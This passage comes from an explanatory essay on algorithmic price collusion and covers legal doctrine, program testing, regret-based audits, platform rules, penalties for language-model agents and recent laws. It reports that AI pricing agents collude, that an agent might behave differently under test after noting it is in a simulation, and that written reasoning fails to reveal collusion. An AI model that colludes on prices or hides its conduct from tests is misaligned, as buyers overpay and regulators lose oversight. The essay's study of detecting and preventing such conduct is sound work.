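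Some critics reject the agreement requirement even for human sellers. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor whose work Posner discusses, argues that tacit collusion should violate the Sherman Act, whoever or whatever sets the price. A buyer who pays 1.78 instead of 1.47 loses the same amount whether or not the sellers agreed on the price. Kaplow's position treats equal harm equally, but it still needs to specify what a seller is supposed to charge.

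The Third Circuit cites scholars who doubt that current doctrine can deal with future pricing technology, and says it does not disagree. Their doubt seems justified for separate agents that use public data. In those cases, the argument that present law is enough depends on the harm being rare or on any remedy doing more damage than the harm, and the field studies do not show how rare the harm is.

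The argument about remedies has also weakened. A court could never inspect a manager's plans for responding to a price cut, so it had to choose between regulating the price and leaving it alone. A pricing program, however, can be copied, tested against simulated rivals and changed. Harrington concluded in 2019 that the law could therefore prohibit certain programs instead of certain prices. Such a rule would have to cover more than programs that retaliate against price cuts, since some programs keep prices high without retaliating.

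## Proposals for detecting, preventing and prohibiting it

To prohibit some pricing programs, an authority needs a way to tell them from ordinary ones. It could examine the program itself or the prices the program has charged. A platform or regulator could also make high prices less profitable without restricting the programs. The laws passed so far are narrower and mostly restrict software that competitors share.

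### Testing the program

Harrington proposes banning the use of pricing programs with properties that support collusion, even if nobody intended them to collude. To find these properties, researchers would let learning agents compete in simulated markets until some markets had high prices and others had competitive ones. They would then look for properties that the agents' strategies had only in the high-priced markets, rerun the simulations without strategies with those properties, and check that prices fell. An authority could look for the same properties in a firm's program by reading its code or by feeding it invented prices and recording its responses.

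Choosing the invented prices is hard, and a tester who tried only price cuts would miss how the agent behaves when its rival keeps prices high. In Calvano and colleagues' typical case, one agent cut its price from 1.78 to 1.58 and the other responded with 1.54. That response alone does not show retaliation, because a seller maximising its profit for a single round would have gone lower, to about 1.52. The agent's behaviour before the cut is more revealing, because it charged 1.78 against a rival at the same price, when about 1.61 would have earned it the most in that round.

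A test's result can also depend on the rival used, because Calvano and colleagues' agents competed much harder against rivals they had not trained with. An authority that tested such an agent against a simulated seller of its own could therefore see competition and approve a program that keeps prices high against its usual rival. A program that passes the test can also learn to charge more afterwards.

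Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, add practical objections to inspecting and testing pricing programs. Reading code takes expensive experts and may expose trade secrets, and the code of a neural network reveals little about what it will do. Testing a program on invented prices covers only a tiny part of the situations it may meet in a real market. A firm could also design its program to hide collusion during tests, as Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to lower their emissions during tests. A language model might do this without its owner intending it, since some of Andon Labs' agents wrote that they were in a simulation.

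The main benefit of testing is that it can stop a program before any buyer overpays. But a ban on retaliation would miss agents that had simply learned badly, and a ban on every response to a price cut would stop sellers from cutting their own prices to compete.

Harrington thinks a new prohibition is necessary, but Sethi argues that existing law can already cover tacit collusion by algorithms. Sethi's argument is that courts tolerate tacit collusion between people only because any rule against it would produce too many errors, and that this reason does not apply to algorithms. The argument depends on an accurate test for algorithmic collusion, and the problems above make it doubtful that one is available.

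### Auditing the prices

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing a pricing program by its results. Their auditor estimates the seller's swap regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have earned by replacing every use of a given price with the same better price, added up over all the prices it charged. The seller passes if its average regret is low enough.

Suppose both sellers in the standard market hold their price at 1.92. Each earns about 0.337 a round, but could have earned about 0.412 by charging 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.92. Each seller's regret is therefore about 0.07 a round, or 22 per cent of its profit, and the auditor flags both. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, neither could have earned more by changing its price alone, so both pass.

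The auditor needs to know, for each round, the price charged, the quantity sold and the probability with which the program chose each possible price, but not rivals' prices or the program's code. To estimate how much the seller would have sold at another price, the auditor divides the sales in each round at that price by the probability of charging it. If a program charges 1.66 in a tenth of rounds, chosen at random, and sells 0.62 units each time, the auditor records 6.2 for those rounds and zero for the others. The average is 0.62, which is what the seller would have sold per round by charging 1.66 throughout.

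This takes a lot of data. Hartline, Long and Zhang prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest of them, $\alpha$ the accepted risk of error and $\underline{\pi}$ the lowest probability with which the program charges any price. Sellers with regret up to $r$ should pass and those with regret above $2r$ should fail. With 15 prices up to 1.97, a 5 per cent risk of error, at least a 1 per cent chance of each price, and $r$ set so that sellers charging 1.92 fail, the formula gives about 120 billion rounds, or more than 13 million years at one price an hour.

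The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and far less data may be enough in practice. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated Q-learning agents for a million rounds, and their estimates came reasonably close to the true regret. But they compared those estimates directly with the limit, without adding the full test's margin of error. By their formula, that margin would be about 150 with these data, while the true regret was 0.012, so the full test would have failed every seller. They accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales, and describe reducing the data it needs as an open problem.

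### What the auditor doesn't know

The auditor also has to know roughly what the product costs the seller. If the cost is uncertain, the auditor uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best. In the standard market, the true cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 1.92. That price would be competitive if the sellers' cost were 1.53, so an auditor who could not rule out that cost would have to pass two sellers charging the monopoly price. Similarly, a price of 1.78 would be competitive for sellers with a cost of 1.35.

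Hartline and colleagues found this problem in their 2025 simulations. The agents' costs were 0.1 and 0.2, and they usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first agent's true cost, its estimated regret was 0.012, twice the limit used as an example. Assuming a cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would pass the agent. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and note that suppliers could be required to record the costs entered into their software. Such an investigation is slower and more expensive than an automatic test, but easier than working out the right price, because it needs only an upper limit on cost.

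The audit can also fail sellers that are not colluding. The 2024 version required programs to charge every price occasionally. With 15 prices and a 1 per cent chance of each, a competitive seller would price at random 15 per cent of the time and lose about 3 per cent of its profit. The 2025 version drops this requirement, but the auditor must assume that any price the seller has not tried would have been as profitable as possible. Consider a shop that always charges the competitive price of 1.47. Because it has never tried a lower price, the auditor has to assume that a price just below 1.47 would have sold to every buyer and earned almost 0.47. The shop earns only 0.223, so it fails the audit even though it is competing.

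Sellers that price badly also fail the audit. This is useful when bad learning leads to prices that are far too high, as it did for Asker and colleagues' agents. But a shop that charges less than its most profitable price also has regret, unless the auditor can explain the low price by a low cost. Hartline and colleagues reply that sellers buy pricing software to maximise profit and can easily find programs that do it well. Their reply is reasonable for a large online seller, but less so for a small shop that prices low to win regular customers.

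### Whether the no-regret results undermine the audit

In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study, prices stay high even though one of the two sellers has no swap regret. An auditor who checked only that seller would find nothing wrong, but one who checked both would catch the other seller.

An audit that used ordinary regret would be much weaker. Hartline and colleagues proved in 2025 that a seller can manipulate a rival that uses a common kind of no-regret algorithm, so that both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more. Neither seller has ordinary regret in the long run, so both would pass such an audit.

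The stricter audit can also fail sellers whose conduct has always been legal. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's study, a slow seller charged 1.64 because it knew that a faster rival would respond, and the rival charged 1.54. Given the rival's price, the slow seller would have earned about 7 per cent more at 1.50, so a strict auditor would flag it. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this consequence because they regard programs that take rivals' reactions into account as problematic, although courts have refused to make sellers ignore those reactions. The audit would give courts a workable order to impose, but it would make price leadership illegal along with collusion.

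Chassang and Ortner propose a version that prevents collusion instead of detecting it. Each seller would attach a monitoring program to its pricing software to keep regret low. The authority would then not have to punish sellers afterwards, but the program would restrict price leadership in the same way.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

A platform can make price cuts more rewarding without inspecting anyone's software. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that direct buyers towards sellers that cut their prices. An earlier version (2020) calls the simpler rule price-directed prominence.

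Suppose the platform in the standard market shows buyers only the cheaper of the two products. If the sellers charge the same price, each appears half the time. A seller that undercuts its rival by a cent then takes all the sales and almost doubles its profit, whereas without the rule, the best price cut from the monopoly price raises profit by only 22 per cent. The discount factor needed to keep prices high rises from 0.39 to 0.50. Patient sellers can therefore still collude, and if they do, buyers may be worse off than before:

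| | Price | Buyers' surplus per person |
|---|---|---|
| Both products shown, sellers compete | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Both products shown, sellers collude | 1.92 | 0.33 |
| Only the cheaper shown, sellers compete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the cheaper shown, sellers collude | 1.80 | 0.29 |

If sellers compete under the rule, the price falls to cost, and buyers gain despite having less choice. The price also falls if sellers collude, but buyers then lose more from the reduced choice than they save.

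Johnson and colleagues reach the more optimistic theoretical conclusion that steering can help buyers a great deal even if sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with pricing algorithms, however, the gains may require rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. Under a simple rule, algorithms can take turns being the cheapest and share the profits. If a seller that cuts its price keeps an advantage in later rounds, its rival cannot simply take the next turn.

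Such rules need little information, all of which the platform already has. But they put an equally cheap rival at a disadvantage because of what happened earlier, which could discourage new sellers. They also depend on the platform wanting low prices, and a platform that earns a percentage of each sale may prefer high ones.

### Warnings and penalties for language-model agents

The owner of a language-model agent can also tell it not to collude. Garra compared this with two stronger measures, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and Fish and colleagues' two sets of instructions. In one version, Garra warned the agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise prices that stayed above the competitive level. Another version deducted an unexplained penalty from the agents' profits, and the third added a seller that charged random prices close to 1.47. Garra ran each version seven times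 with each set of instructions.

| Measure | Average price, profitability text | Average price, undercutting text | Runs above the competitive price, profitability text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.39 in the last. With the profitability text, the warning removed more than half of the price increase and the penalty removed most of it.

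The penalty depends on a running total of overcharges. If $p$ is the seller's price and $q$ its sales, the total $X$ after round $t$ is

$$X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1} + 0.15\,(p_t - 1.47)\,q_t$$

with nothing added when the price is below 1.47. The agent loses this total multiplied by a probability of detection, which is at least 2 per cent once the first 25 rounds are over. It rises when prices have been high for 25 rounds, and rises further when they have just gone up. If both agents always charge 1.92, the probability is 66 per cent and each loses about 0.163 of its profit of 0.337 a round. That leaves 0.174, less than the 0.223 it would earn under competition.

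Two sellers that coordinated perfectly and kept their price constant would still do best at about 1.65 under this penalty. The agents ended well below that price, perhaps because the extra penalty for price increases discouraged them from trying higher prices. Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised the penalty.

To calculate the penalty, a regulator must know the competitive price and the monopoly price. In most real markets it knows neither, and if it did, it could compare them with what sellers charge. The third seller avoids this problem, but someone has to run a real business and keep its prices low. Prices below the competitive level may also drive out efficient sellers. The experiment used one model and seven runs per version, so it can show which measures look promising but not how much each would lower prices elsewhere.

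### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a larger comparison in the market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. In one version, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division. In another, one program checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and a second program imposed sanctions. The sanctions began with a warning and rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with suspension as a last resort. The agents read their current status before each decision and could earn credits by dividing the market less.

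| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Each column covers 90 runs across six pairings of models. Sanctions reduced the collusion score in all six pairings. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents had higher collusion scores with the written prohibition than with no rule.

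A fine deters collusion if its probability multiplied by its size exceeds the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' version of this market, dividing the products raised each firm's profit by 356 a round, to 1,800. A fine of 35 per cent of that profit would cost a firm 630, so the authority would have to impose it in at least 57 per cent of rounds to deter collusion. If the fine were 100 per cent, 20 per cent of rounds would be enough.

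The results probably overstate the benefit to buyers. The collusion score measures how concentrated production is and how much each firm specialises, and the monitoring program penalises both. Agents could improve their score by spreading production more evenly without producing more in total, but buyers gain only if total output rises. Some specialisation is also efficient, since each unit moved to the higher-cost firm to avoid a fine costs 10 more to produce.

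Enforcement was also intensive. The 90 runs produced 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 runs had at least one sanction. A real authority would have to observe every firm's output continuously and act within a few rounds.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that a developer can escape sanctions on an agent by changing it slightly and releasing it under a new name. Fining the company that uses the agent would avoid this. They also warn that harsh sanctions may discourage useful cooperation, and that it is hard to establish which agent caused a joint outcome.

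Reading agents' reasoning would take fewer resources than watching their behaviour, but in *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) conclude from tests of nine models that written reasoning is not a sufficient check for collusion.

### Laws on shared pricing software

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the state's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law prohibits using or supplying such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The data need not be confidential, so a language model that two shops use to set prices might qualify even if it reads only competitors' public prices. The shops would break the law only if there was also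 an agreement or coercion.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This applies to every case under the act, including those that don't involve software. More customers could therefore reach discovery and learn what a pricing program does. But more innocent firms will also have to pay for discovery or settle weak claims.

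New York's law on rental software, in force since December 2025, goes further but covers only housing. It applies to software that collects and analyses rents or similar information from two or more landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations. Because the law is not limited to confidential data, it might even cover a landlord whose own program learns from rivals' advertised rents. It would not cover agents like Hansen and colleagues', which reached high prices without using information about competitors. Such a broad rule may also deprive landlords of a useful way to estimate demand, and a badly chosen rent can leave a home empty.

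San Francisco passed an earlier ban in 2024. It covers only rent-setting software that processes competitors' non-public data, although Hartline and colleagues describe it as prohibiting all algorithmic rent-setting.

US Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in January 2025. The bill would ban pricing algorithms that use or have trained on competitors' non-public data, and would presume an agreement when competitors share such data through an algorithm to raise prices. It would also let antitrust authorities demand information about how a pricing algorithm works. That power could help them investigate separate learning agents, although the ban would not apply to agents that use only public prices. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

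Laws on personalised prices address a different problem from collusion. Personalised pricing doesn't require collusion, since a seller with no competitors can do it, and colluding agents can charge every customer the same price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice may help a customer who suspects unfair treatment, but it doesn't make sellers compete.

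| Law or bill | What it restricts | Would it reach two shops with separate learning agents? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | Shared pricing algorithms, with an agreement or coercion | No |
| New York's rental-software law | Rent recommendations from several landlords' data | No, but it might reach two landlords |
| San Francisco's ordinance | Rent-setting with competitors' non-public data | No |
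| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (bill) | Pricing with competitors' non-public data | Not if they use public prices |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Undisclosed use of customers' personal data | Only if they personalise prices |

### What the authorities advise

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sees a broader risk than these laws address. Its *AI and collusion* (March 2026) says that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. It advises firms to keep competitors' confidential information out of their pricing and, where necessary, to audit their data and algorithms. For language models, it suggests testing how prompts affect prices and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Firms can do this cheaply, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' results suggest that they should not rely on the instructions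 alone.

The CMA also says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and has extended its leniency policy to firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Rewards and leniency work only if someone knows about the conduct. They may help expose a shared service that pools confidential data, but the owners of two separate learning agents may not know of any collusion to confess.

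According to the authority, pricing software can lower a firm's costs, make it easier for new firms to enter a market, and adjust prices quickly when supply or demand changes. A strict rule could reduce these benefits. Easier entry is especially valuable because Calvano and colleagues' agents colluded less when another seller entered and left at random. A rule that made pricing software too expensive for small sellers could therefore discourage entry and help collusion persist.

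The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are reconsidering their guidance on how competitors may collaborate. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines because they no longer considered them reliable, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 they asked the public whether new guidance should cover algorithmic pricing and data sharing, among other topics. Comments were due by 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026), and the revision was still under way in July.

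Antitrust specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) want the agencies to restore safe harbours, conditions under which firms can share information without fear of prosecution. Several also want clearer rules for outside pricing software that uses rivals' private data. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* warns that overly detailed guidance could discourage collaboration that benefits customers. Safe harbours would reduce that risk, but a badly drawn one could protect the kind of data pooling alleged in Atlantic City. Guidance on collaboration would barely cover two shops whose owners have never dealt with each other.
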